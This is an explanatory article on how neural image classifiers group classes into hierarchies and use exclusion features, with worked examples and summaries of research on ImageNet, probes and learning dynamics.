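# Class hierarchies and exclusion features in neural classifiers

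## What a neural classifier computes

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. Developers supply many examples labeled with the right class, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The list is usually flat, so "Irish setter", "Sussex spaniel" and "fireboat" are separate entries, and nothing marks the first two as dogs. Researchers who look inside trained classifiers report two kinds of structure that the list lacks. In class hierarchies, related classes lie close together in the network's internal activity. Exclusion features are internal quantities that fall when some particular thing appears in the input.

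### The images and their labels

ImageNet is the larger of two image collections that recur throughout this research. It held 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 headings when *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) described it. The headings come from WordNet, a machine-readable dictionary that groups synonyms into sets and links each set to more general ones. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) gives the example that birds are vertebrates and vertebrates are organisms.

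People who train a network "on ImageNet" usually mean a smaller, 1,000-class set from an annual competition. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives its size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each photograph has one label, and the organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet. The list therefore cannot include both "dog" and "Irish setter". Superclasses, which are coarse categories containing several classes, exist only in WordNet, so a researcher who wants one has to trace each class to its ancestors there.

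The 1,000 ImageNet classes cover the world unevenly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that more than 100 of them are breeds of dog, while only three (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) fall under "person". An average over the classes therefore gives dogs more than a tenth of the weight. WordNet groups classes by meaning rather than appearance. It puts a grey whale under mammals and a great white shark under fish, though photographs of both tend to show a large grey body in the sea. Agreement between a network and WordNet is thus easiest to get where classes with similar meanings also look alike.

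CIFAR-10 is far smaller. It contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). It suits experiments that require training many networks from scratch, because it has few classes and they divide clearly into two groups.

### From a photograph to a predicted class

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds one further number, its bias. Then it applies the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation:

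activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 3 − 3 + 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum drops to −0.5 and ReLU sets the activation to zero. A sum of −50 would also give zero, so a strongly suppressed unit has the same activation after ReLU as one that simply received no relevant input.

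Training sets the weights and biases. An active unit excites a later unit if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines these weights directly in InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the ImageNet competition's classification task in 2014. Some of its units respond to curves at a particular angle. These units receive positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

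Neural classifiers have hidden layers, the layers between input and output, because a single step from input to output is usually too weak. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a classifier that takes this single step, computing one weighted sum of the inputs for each class. This is rarely enough, because labels rarely depend on the pixels in such a simple way. Adding more layers of weighted sums would not help by itself, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The extra layers help only because a ReLU is applied between them.

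InceptionV1 applies the same units to every overlapping patch of an image, so each unit produces a grid of activations. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what these activations correspond to. They fed one million ImageNet images through the network, recorded the activations at one random patch of each, and placed similar activations near each other on a flat map. For each cell of the map, they then generated a synthetic picture that would produce the cell's average activation. The pictures for an early layer showed textures and simple patterns. Those for a middle layer showed eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share. Those for the last layer before the output resembled the classes themselves much more closely.

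In one worked example, the activations that raise the score for "fireboat" somewhat before the end of the network fall into separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The windows cluster raises the score for "streetcar" even more than for "fireboat", so windows alone would give the wrong answer, but water in the background distinguishes the two classes.

At the end the network averages over the patches, which leaves one list of activations for the whole picture. Call this list h; it is the last hidden layer. Each class k has its own weights w_k and bias b_k, and the network computes one score per class:

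z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up. These scores are the logits. No ReLU follows, so they may be negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

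### Only differences between logits count

Adding the same number c to every logit does not change the probabilities. Since exp(z + c) equals exp(c) times exp(z), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of any two probabilities, p_i / p_j, equals exp(z_i − z_j).

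Three classes with invented logits show what this means in practice.

| Logits (setter, spaniel, fireboat) | Irish setter | Sussex spaniel | Fireboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 15, 14, 10 (ten added to each) | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 6, 4, 0 (setter raised by one) | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 5, 3, 0 (spaniel lowered by one) | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

Evidence against competing classes can raise a class's probability just as evidence for that class can. Raising the setter's logit has almost the same effect on the prediction as lowering the spaniel's. The two changes differ only in their effect on the fireboat's probability, which was already very low. Lowering both the spaniel's and the fireboat's logits by one gives exactly the probabilities in the third row.

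A unit's weight to one class is hard to interpret without comparing it with the unit's weights to the other classes, because the class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is (w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j), so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the class probabilities unchanged. For example, a unit with a weight of −1 to "Irish setter" might look like evidence against setters, but if its weight to every other class is −3, increasing its activation makes "Irish setter" more probable.

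Training uses the same probabilities. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes the standard set-up, in which training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It depends only on the correct class's probability, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a spaniel or a fireboat. But the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, so training pushes down the logits of more probable wrong classes more strongly. If the photograph in the first row of the table does show a setter, the derivative is 0.268 for the spaniel logit and 0.005 for the fireboat logit. Most of the correction therefore goes to the classes that the network currently confuses with the correct one. Among ImageNet's dogs, these will often be sibling classes, meaning classes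 under the same superclass.

### Features as units and as directions

A feature, in the broad sense, is something inside the network whose value tracks a property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single unit. Olah and colleagues made a careful case that some units detect curves. Synthetic curves activate these units, and as a picture rotates, one detector gradually stops responding while the detector for the next orientation starts. A version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. They acknowledge that researchers disagree over how many units have such a clear meaning.

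Other features combine the activations of several units. The activations of a layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate per unit. A direction in that space gives the weights for a weighted sum of the activations. In a layer of two units, for example, the direction (1, −1) gives the first activation minus the second. A single unit corresponds to a direction with a one in one place and zeros elsewhere.

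Whether single units deserve special attention depends on the layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units' own axes matter to the computation. Transformer language models also have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. No operation there acts on the coordinates one by one, so a feature may lie along any direction. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it, so that changing the activation changes what the network does. The field has not agreed on this or any other definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, treats the lack of clarity about what features are as one of the most significant open questions.

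Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to look beyond units. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic pictures that maximise its activation show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no common element that would explain the mixture.

The best-known explanation is superposition. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small ReLU networks, given five features to store in two dimensions, can store more features than dimensions when each feature is rarely present. The features interfere slightly when they occur together, but they seldom do. The units' axes need not line up with the stored directions, so one unit can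 cut across several of them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Superposition also seems to occur in a real network, InceptionV1. A middle layer contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over units that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image patch, so later layers can still tell them apart.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three alternatives, one of which is that a network could store a few features at right angles to each other, in directions that don't line up with individual units.

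Some units respond to seemingly unrelated things for a reason. Carter and colleagues found a detector that responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark, which look somewhat alike. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the prediction changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 training images each, and the prediction changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. A label such as "shark-mouth detector" can therefore describe most of what activates a unit but miss something that changes the prediction.

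### Grouping and exclusion

The first claim about trained classifiers is that they sort classes into broad groups. A classifier that mislabels an Irish setter usually names another dog, as a person would. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* put the 1,000 ImageNet classes in WordNet order and found that the classifiers' mistakes fell into WordNet's groups, although the classifiers had not used the hierarchy in training. This is good evidence about the errors but weaker evidence about the computation, because setters and spaniels look alike. A network that compared only fur and ears would also confuse them, even if nothing in it corresponded to "dog".

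The second claim is that classifiers use features of exclusion. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same two breeds. A network can recognise an Irish setter by its own snout and feet, and the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout can further increase its confidence. Softmax accounts for some of this effect, since anything that lowers the spaniel's logit raises the setter's probability. The more specific claim is that adding a concept to the input lowers the activation of a unit inside the network, which Hesse and colleagues call an encoded absence. Negative weights and ReLU are enough to build such a unit. Only experiments on trained networks can settle whether training produces these units and whether the prediction depends on them.

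## What it means for a classifier to group its classes, and how grouping is measured

Saying that a network groups its dog classes together can mean three things. It can be about errors, meaning that when the network mislabels a dog, it usually assigns another dog class. It can be about activations, meaning that the class means (the average activation vectors over all inputs of each class) are closer together within a superclass than across superclasses. Or it can be about computation, meaning that the network first identifies an input as a dog and then uses that result to identify it as an Irish setter. Most of the available evidence concerns errors and activations. Neither kind of grouping implies that the network computes the superclass as an intermediate step, as a small example shows.

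### Four classes and two classifiers

Suppose the last hidden layer has three units and the class means are as follows:

- cat (1, 0.5, 0)
- dog (1, −0.5, 0)
- car (−1, 0, 0.5)
- truck (−1, 0, −0.5)

A ReLU cannot produce negative activations, so these numbers are best read as deviations from each unit's average. Subtracting a unit's average from its activation on every input does not change the distances.

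The distance from cat to dog is √(0² + 1² + 0²) = 1. The distance from cat to car is √(2² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = √4.5, or about 2.12. By symmetry, car and truck are also 1 apart, and each animal is about 2.12 from each vehicle. The activations therefore group the classes into animals and vehicles.

Two different classifiers could read this layer. Call the three activations x, y and z. The flat classifier computes one weighted sum per class, using the class mean as the weights and no biases:

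cat = x + 0.5y, dog = x − 0.5y, car = −x + 0.5z, truck = −x − 0.5z

The staged classifier first checks whether x is positive. If it is, the input counts as an animal, and the sign of y decides between cat and dog. Otherwise the input counts as a vehicle, and the sign of z decides between car and truck.

Both classifiers label all four class means correctly, and both mostly confuse siblings. In the flat classifier, a disturbance of just over 0.5 can change the label of an average cat to "dog", while changing it to a vehicle takes more than 1.06. For the staged classifier, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. But only the staged classifier chooses a superclass. The flat classifier adds x into the same sums as y and z, so strong evidence for a particular vehicle can outweigh weak evidence for animals in general. With activations of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the flat classifier scores car at 0.3 and cat at 0.15,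 so it answers "car". Because x is positive, the staged classifier answers "cat".

To tell the two classifiers apart, a researcher would have to intervene on the activations or test inputs on which the classifiers disagree. The class means and the number of errors would not be enough.

### Sorting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Correct answers fall on the diagonal. Grouped errors form square blocks along the diagonal, but only when the classes are sorted so that siblings are next to each other, as Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) point out in *Hypernym Bias*. An order taken from WordNet is a fair test because it does not depend on the errors. If the researcher chooses the order that makes the blocks clearest, some blocks will appear even when the errors are random.

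Errors can also fall within a large superclass by chance. ImageNet has so many dog classes that a random wrong answer to a picture of a dog would name another dog class about one time in ten. Superclasses should therefore be compared with random groups of the same sizes. Malashin and colleagues found that far more errors fall within real superclasses than within these random groups.

The matrix records only the network's top answer, so it does not show when "spaniel" came a close second to "setter". A very accurate network also makes few errors to sort. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, raise the practical objection that the method of *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* requires a person to inspect the sorted matrix on a screen. They wanted a score that could be used to compare networks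 automatically and that drew on the hidden layers as well as the answers.

### Building a tree from distances

Hierarchical clustering turns a table of distances into a tree. The usual version starts with each class in its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats until one is left. In the example, it merges cat with dog and car with truck, each at a distance of 1, and then joins the two pairs at 2.12. The tree has an animal branch and a vehicle branch, although the algorithm had no information about either category.

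The algorithm needs a rule for the distance between clusters that contain several classes. It can use the average distance over all pairs of classes from the two clusters, the smallest distance or the largest. These rules give the same result here because all four distances between animals and vehicles are equal, but on real data they can produce different trees.

Class means can also mislead when the photographs of one class fall into two separate clumps, because the mean then lies between the clumps, where there may be no photographs. Malashin and colleagues avoid this by comparing individual images. They take two separate samples from each class and measure the proportion of images in one class's first sample that lie within a given radius of at least one image in another class's second sample. They average this proportion over a range of radii to get a similarity between 0 and 1, then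 subtract the similarity from 1 to get a distance.

They had trouble using ordinary distances between activation vectors because the spacing of the points changes during training, so they first passed the activations through UMAP. This algorithm places points in a space of fewer dimensions (ten, in this case) and evens out differences in density, so the resulting distances depend partly on UMAP itself.

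A tree usually distorts the distances somewhat. The cophenetic distance between two classes is the height at which their branches join, which is 1 for cat and dog and 2.12 for cat and car. The cophenetic correlation normally measures how well these heights match the original distances. In the example they match exactly, so the correlation is 1. If the cat were closer to the car than to the truck, the tree would still give both pairs the same height, and the correlation would be lower.

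Some papers use the term differently. Malashin and colleagues use "cophenetic correlation coefficient" to mean the correlation between two distance matrices, one from the network and the other from WordNet, without building a tree from the activations. A high value in their sense means that the network's distances agree with WordNet's, whereas a high value in the normal sense means only that the distances fit some tree, which could group cats with trucks.

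### Comparing distances with a taxonomy

A simple way to measure the distance between two classes in a taxonomy is to count the links between them. If cat and dog are directly under "animal", car and truck are directly under "vehicle", and "animal" and "vehicle" are directly under the root, then siblings such as cat and dog are two links apart, and all other pairs of these four classes are four links apart.

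| Pair | Distance between class means | Links in the taxonomy | Links with dog and car swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| car, truck | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| cat, car | 2.12 | 4 | 2 |
| dog, truck | 2.12 | 4 | 2 |
| cat, truck | 2.12 | 4 | 4 |
| dog, car | 2.12 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the distances and the links is 1. It falls to −0.5 after the swap, which pairs cats with cars in the taxonomy.

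The swap is a small case of a general check for whether the agreement is better than chance. The check is needed because hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any data, including random numbers, and someone who looks through a large tree will usually find a few branches that make sense. A researcher can shuffle the class names many times, recompute the correlation each time, and count how often a shuffled version does as well as the real one. Four classes are too few for this, because there are only three ways to divide them into pairs, so a third of all shuffles give a perfect correlation. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are more useful, because only one of the 210 ways to choose four of them as the vehicles is correct.

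The shuffle has to move whole classes rather than single distances. A thousand classes give 499,500 pairs, but each class appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Treating them as independent would make almost any correlation look significant.

Beating the shuffles rules out luck, but the correlation could still arise because related classes look alike. A correlation computed from raw pixels might beat the shuffles too, so it helps to have a second baseline, such as the pixels themselves or an untrained network.

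Malashin and colleagues found that the correlation between their UMAP distances and WordNet reached at most about 0.6 in the top layers and was consistently lower in the lower layers. A single figure for a whole network can hide this difference between layers.

### A taxonomy from units that are active together

Horta and colleagues tried to recover the taxonomy itself. They started from a co-activation graph, in which every unit of the network is a node, including the output unit for each class. Two nodes are connected if their activations have a rank correlation above 0.3 over a set of test images. For units that produce a grid of activations, they used the average over the grid.

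Horta and colleagues then used an existing algorithm to give each node a position in space, with closely connected nodes near each other. They tried two, Node2Vec and FastRP. Next they applied hierarchical clustering to get a tree and matched its clusters to WordNet categories. The match score for a cluster and a category is twice the number of classes they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. For example, if the category "animal" held only cat and dog, a cluster of cat, dog and truck would match it with a score of 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. They assigned categories to clusters to get the best overall match and deleted the clusters left over.

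Finally they compared the links in the extracted taxonomy with those in WordNet. Their score, the F-score, is 1 if the two sets of links are identical and 0 if they have none in common. The direct version counts only links between a category and its immediate parent. It marks "a German shepherd is a dog" as wrong, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The transitive version accepts any ancestor, so it marks the same link as right. These are the best scores with Node2Vec:

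| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) or ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same ResNet with superclass training | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. VGG-16 and the ResNets are standard image classifiers. The networks in the last row had extra branches that learned superclass labels during training.

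The most important comparison in this table is with the untrained network, which has a direct score of 0.22 on ImageNet. Some agreement is built in, because the procedure uses WordNet to name the clusters and then checks the names against WordNet. Training roughly doubles the direct score and raises the transitive score from almost nothing to 0.34 or more. This is good evidence that the trained networks' activations carry information about WordNet's categories. The scores are still well below 1, even though each is the best of several settings.

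The differences between the trained networks are less certain. Horta and colleagues tested them statistically, but their samples were the scores of the same networks under different analysis settings. This tests whether a difference holds when the clustering rule changes, but not whether it would hold if the networks were trained again. The choice of algorithm also has a large effect. In a separate check, they correlated the similarity of classes in the graph with their similarity in WordNet. For ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.43 with Node2Vec and 0.54 with FastRP, a larger difference than the gains of 0.05 and 0.07 from superclass training.

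Units can be active together without one contributing to the other. The outputs for "cat" and "dog" may both rise when a picture contains fur, which is enough to connect them in the graph. The extracted taxonomy describes how activations group, though Horta and colleagues present it as an explanation of the network's decisions.

### Reading the superclass with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. To probe for superclasses, a researcher freezes the network, records one layer's activations for many images, trains the probe to predict "animal" or "vehicle", and tests it on new images. Unlike a clustering algorithm, a probe can ignore most of the activations, so it will find an animal direction even if that direction accounts for little of the distance between classes.

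This sensitivity is also a weakness, because a probe can separate arbitrary groups as well as meaningful ones. In the four-class example, the value of x separates animals from vehicles, but y + z is 0.5 for cat and car and −0.5 for dog and truck, so a probe can also separate {cat, car} from {dog, truck} without error. Whenever a layer has enough units and the class means are in general position, a linear probe can separate any grouping of the classes. Measured along the best direction for each grouping, the gap between the two groups is 2 for animals and vehicles and about 0.71 for the arbitrary pairs, so variation of individual images around their class means will cause more errors in the arbitrary grouping. A probe's accuracy on real superclasses means little unless it is compared with its accuracy on random groups of the same sizes.

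A stricter version of the test holds out some of the subclasses. In BREEDS, a set of benchmarks built from ImageNet, a probe learns "dog" from certain breeds, such as Dalmatians, and is tested on others, such as poodles. A probe that had only memorised a list of breeds would fail. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, ran this test on three sizes of vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three had been trained on ImageNet's labels. The smallest did best and the largest did worst, so superclasses are not necessarily easier to read from a bigger network. The networks had already seen all the breeds in training, so the held-out breeds were new only to the probe.

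Probes on successive layers give indirect evidence about how a network computes its answer. If a network settled the superclass first and used its later layers to distinguish the classes within it, a probe on a middle layer should identify the superclass about as accurately as a probe on the last layer. Malashin and colleagues found no such middle layer in ResNet-50. Accuracy kept rising towards the last layer for both superclasses and individual classes. This counts against the simplest staged account, in which the coarse decision is complete before the fine one begins, but is compatible with a network that refines both at once. Even a very accurate probe shows only that information about the superclass is available in a layer, and the network may not use it.

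### Whose hierarchy is the standard?

WordNet has been the reference so far, but the number of links between two classes depends partly on how many intermediate categories its editors chose to include. The full version also allows a category to have several parents. Malashin and colleagues used the full version for their distances but a simplified tree for their superclasses.

People's judgements are an alternative standard. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed 473 participants sets of three photographs and asked which was the odd one out. Each set went to five people, and the majority answer became the standard. The photographs came from ImageNet, whose classes the researchers merged into 717 WordNet superclasses and sampled evenly, so that dogs would not dominate. There were three kinds of set:

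- coarse: three images from three different categories
- fine: three images from the same category
- class-boundary: two images from one category and one from another

A network's answer comes from the dot products of the activation vectors for each pair of images. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

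| Network or comparison | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L), ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 46.5% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP, images paired with text | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2, images without labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in words | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| One person against the majority of the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

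The large vision transformer is nearly perfect at picking out the one image in three that belongs to a different class, which is what its training rewarded. On coarse sets it scores 35%, barely better than chance. People also find coarse sets hard. They took a median of 3.25 seconds over them, against 2.04 for class-boundary sets, and agreed with one another 62% of the time, which is still far above the model's score.

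The dot product is larger for longer vectors, so it could favour images that activate the network strongly. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of images, one from the network and one from people. The score is the rank correlation between the tables. For the network's table, they used the correlation between activation vectors, which does not depend on the vectors' length. The human tables came from two earlier experiments in which participants arranged pictures on a screen, with similar objects close together. The large vision transformer's correlations with people were 0.04 and 0.10, and DINOv2's were 0.49 and 0.46, so vector length does not explain the large vision transformer's weak agreement with people.

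These results seem to conflict with the correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between ImageNet classifiers and WordNet. The networks and distance measures differ, and the choice of classes probably explains part of the conflict. ImageNet has large families of dogs and birds whose members look alike and are also close together in WordNet, which raises a correlation over all 1,000 classes. Sampling evenly from 717 superclasses removes most of this effect and tests how the families relate to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a smaller vision transformer that places lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Such a network can confuse lizards mainly with other lizards and still have no group that corresponds to "animal".

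A network may contain coarse information even when it matches poorly in overall similarity, because that information can count for too little in the total. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear transformation to human judgements of a separate set of 1,854 objects, without changing the network. SigLIP's accuracy on coarse sets rose from 46.9% to 68.2%, so its activations already contained most of what was needed. The large vision transformer improved only from 35.5% to 41.8%. A less constrained transformation might have found more, but on this evidence the network trained on class labels has much less coarse structure to recover.

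They then used a version of SigLIP adjusted to imitate people to generate answers for ten million sets of ImageNet images, and retrained the other networks to reproduce those answers. The large vision transformer reached 68.6% on coarse sets, the highest figure of all. It can exceed the human figure because answers are scored against the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority. The same architecture can therefore learn a coarse arrangement close to people's, which suggests that ordinary training on class labels does little to produce one.

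Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that it may vary between individuals and cultures and that it contains contradictions. Their measure does not account for context, although people would group animals differently for a zoo than for a cookery book.

A third possibility is to take the hierarchy from the network itself. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) proposes a framework that relates the class hierarchy implicit in a network to the mistakes it makes on real images. This approach suits a researcher who wants to predict a network's behaviour, since a tree that puts grey whales beside sharks may predict its errors better than WordNet does. But a tree built from a set of activations will agree with those activations, so testing it against them would be circular. The tree has to predict something that wasn't used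 to build it, such as which classes the network will confuse in new photographs.

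## Coarse distinctions are learned before fine ones

Researchers can repeat these measurements during training to see when the groups appear. In image classifiers, they appear early. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* shows confusion matrices for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, at several points in training. After one epoch (one full pass through the training images), a block of natural objects and a block of artifacts are already visible. Subgroups emerge inside these blocks in the second epoch. By the final epoch, most of the remaining confusion is within narrow groups.

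A mathematical model gives a reason why broad distinctions might come first. It also gives the conditions under which they would not.

### A network with an exact solution

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no ReLU. Without a ReLU, the hidden layer does not let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. The paper's networks receive the name of an item, such as a canary, and learn to output the item's properties, such as "can fly".

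The four classes used earlier make a small example. Suppose the input is the name of a class and the network has to produce that class's three numbers, x, y and z. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table of these numbers into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between classes with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value measures its strength. The three columns of this table are mutually perpendicular, so each column is a mode and its strength is its length. With the classes in the order cat, dog, car, truck, the columns are:

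- x is 1, 1, −1, −1. It separates animals from vehicles, with strength √4 = 2.
- y is 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0. It separates cats from dogs, with strength √0.5, or about 0.71.
- z is 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5. It separates cars from trucks, also with strength 0.71.

The network learns each mode independently of the others. Let s be the mode's strength in the data, a(t) the strength the network has learned by time t, and a₀ the small value it starts from. Then

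a(t) = s · exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The curve is S-shaped because a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so growth is slow while both are near zero. Growth speeds up as the weights increase, then slows as a approaches s because little error remains. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s/τ, so a stronger mode grows faster from the start.

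The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned if a₀ is 0.01. The last column is for a shallow network, which has no hidden layer and starts from zero.

| Time | Animals and vehicles (s = 2) | Cats and dogs (s = 0.71) | Either mode, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 22% | 6% | 63% |
| 2τ | 94% | 20% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 94% | 99% |

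At time 2τ, the deep network separates animals from vehicles almost completely but has learned only a fifth of the difference between cats and dogs. The shallow network follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so at any given time it has learned the same fraction of both distinctions. In this model, learning the coarse distinction first therefore requires a hidden layer as well as unequal strengths.

Saxe and colleagues point out that, because of this delay, a network that has learned the broad modes but not yet the fine ones assigns each item some of its relatives' properties. In their example, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls, although no salmon in the data flies. The shallow network's estimates never rise and fall in this way.

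The solution also gives the distances between classes in the hidden layer. In the four-class example, cat starts out as far from dog as from car. By 1.5τ, it is about three times as far from car as from dog. By the end of training, this ratio has fallen to about 1.4 because the network has learned the fine modes too. Grouping is therefore strongest partway through training, even though the training data stay the same.

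### When broad modes are the strong ones

Saxe and colleagues generated data with a known hierarchy by passing features down an evolutionary tree, where each feature had a small chance of changing on each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore have similar features. In such data, broader splits have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first.

Other data can reverse the order. If cat and dog had values of 1.5 and −1.5 on y, the mode that separates them would have a strength of √4.5, or about 2.12, and the network would learn it before it learned to tell animals from vehicles. Saxe and colleagues construct hierarchies in which the middle or lowest level has the strongest modes because the categories at that level differ greatly. They also consider properties such as male and female, which cut across the hierarchy. Their theory predicts that a network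 learns strong distinctions first, and these are the coarse ones only if sibling classes share most of their features.

Unlike this model, a real classifier has ReLUs and trains on cross-entropy instead of squared error. The model also assumes small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs, and the second assumption matters most here. A flat label is a list with a one for the correct class and zeros for the rest. With flat labels and uncorrelated inputs, every mode would have the same strength and the theory would predict no order of learning. When labels are flat, any hierarchy therefore has to come from the photographs, in which setters and spaniels share fur and ears. This shared content makes the inputs correlated, so the formula does not apply exactly. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to ReLU networks with similar data about canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. It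 still assumes that the network finds the directions of the modes very early in training.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested whether shared inputs are enough to produce grouping when the labels are flat. They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique ID, a colour word and a shape word. The label is one of eight combinations, such as "red circle", and the label "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". The colour words are specific, such as "dark red" or "light red", so the network never receives "red" on its own.

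By epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar activations than inputs that shared neither, even when Zhao and colleagues compared only inputs with different labels. By epoch 10,000, the largest network had moved towards neural collapse, a state in which all classes are equally far apart. Neither colour nor shape is a subcategory of the other, so the experiment tests grouping in general rather than a hierarchy. It shows that a network can form groups that are not specified in its labels, provided the inputs have parts in common.

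### ImageNet classifiers during training

Malashin and colleagues measured the order in which four ImageNet classifiers learn coarse and fine distinctions. Three are convolutional networks: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and MobileNet-V3, which is designed for phones. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer. All four started from random weights and were trained only on the 1,000 flat labels. To score a network on superclasses, the researchers looked up the superclass of its predicted class in WordNet. If the network labels a spaniel "Irish setter", the class is wrong but the superclass, "animal", is right.

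The main test divides the 1,000 classes into three superclasses: 522 classes of artifacts, 398 classes of animals, and 80 others, which include plants, fungi, people and geological formations. Guessing one of three groups is easier than guessing one of 1,000 classes, so superclass accuracy would start higher and rise sooner however the classes were grouped. The control is therefore accuracy on random groups of the same three sizes.

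ResNet-50 took 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the real superclasses and 64 epochs to reach 95% of its best on the random ones. The accuracies after training also differ:

| Network | Classes | Real superclasses | Random superclasses | Errors inside the real superclass | Errors inside the random superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 89% | 41% |
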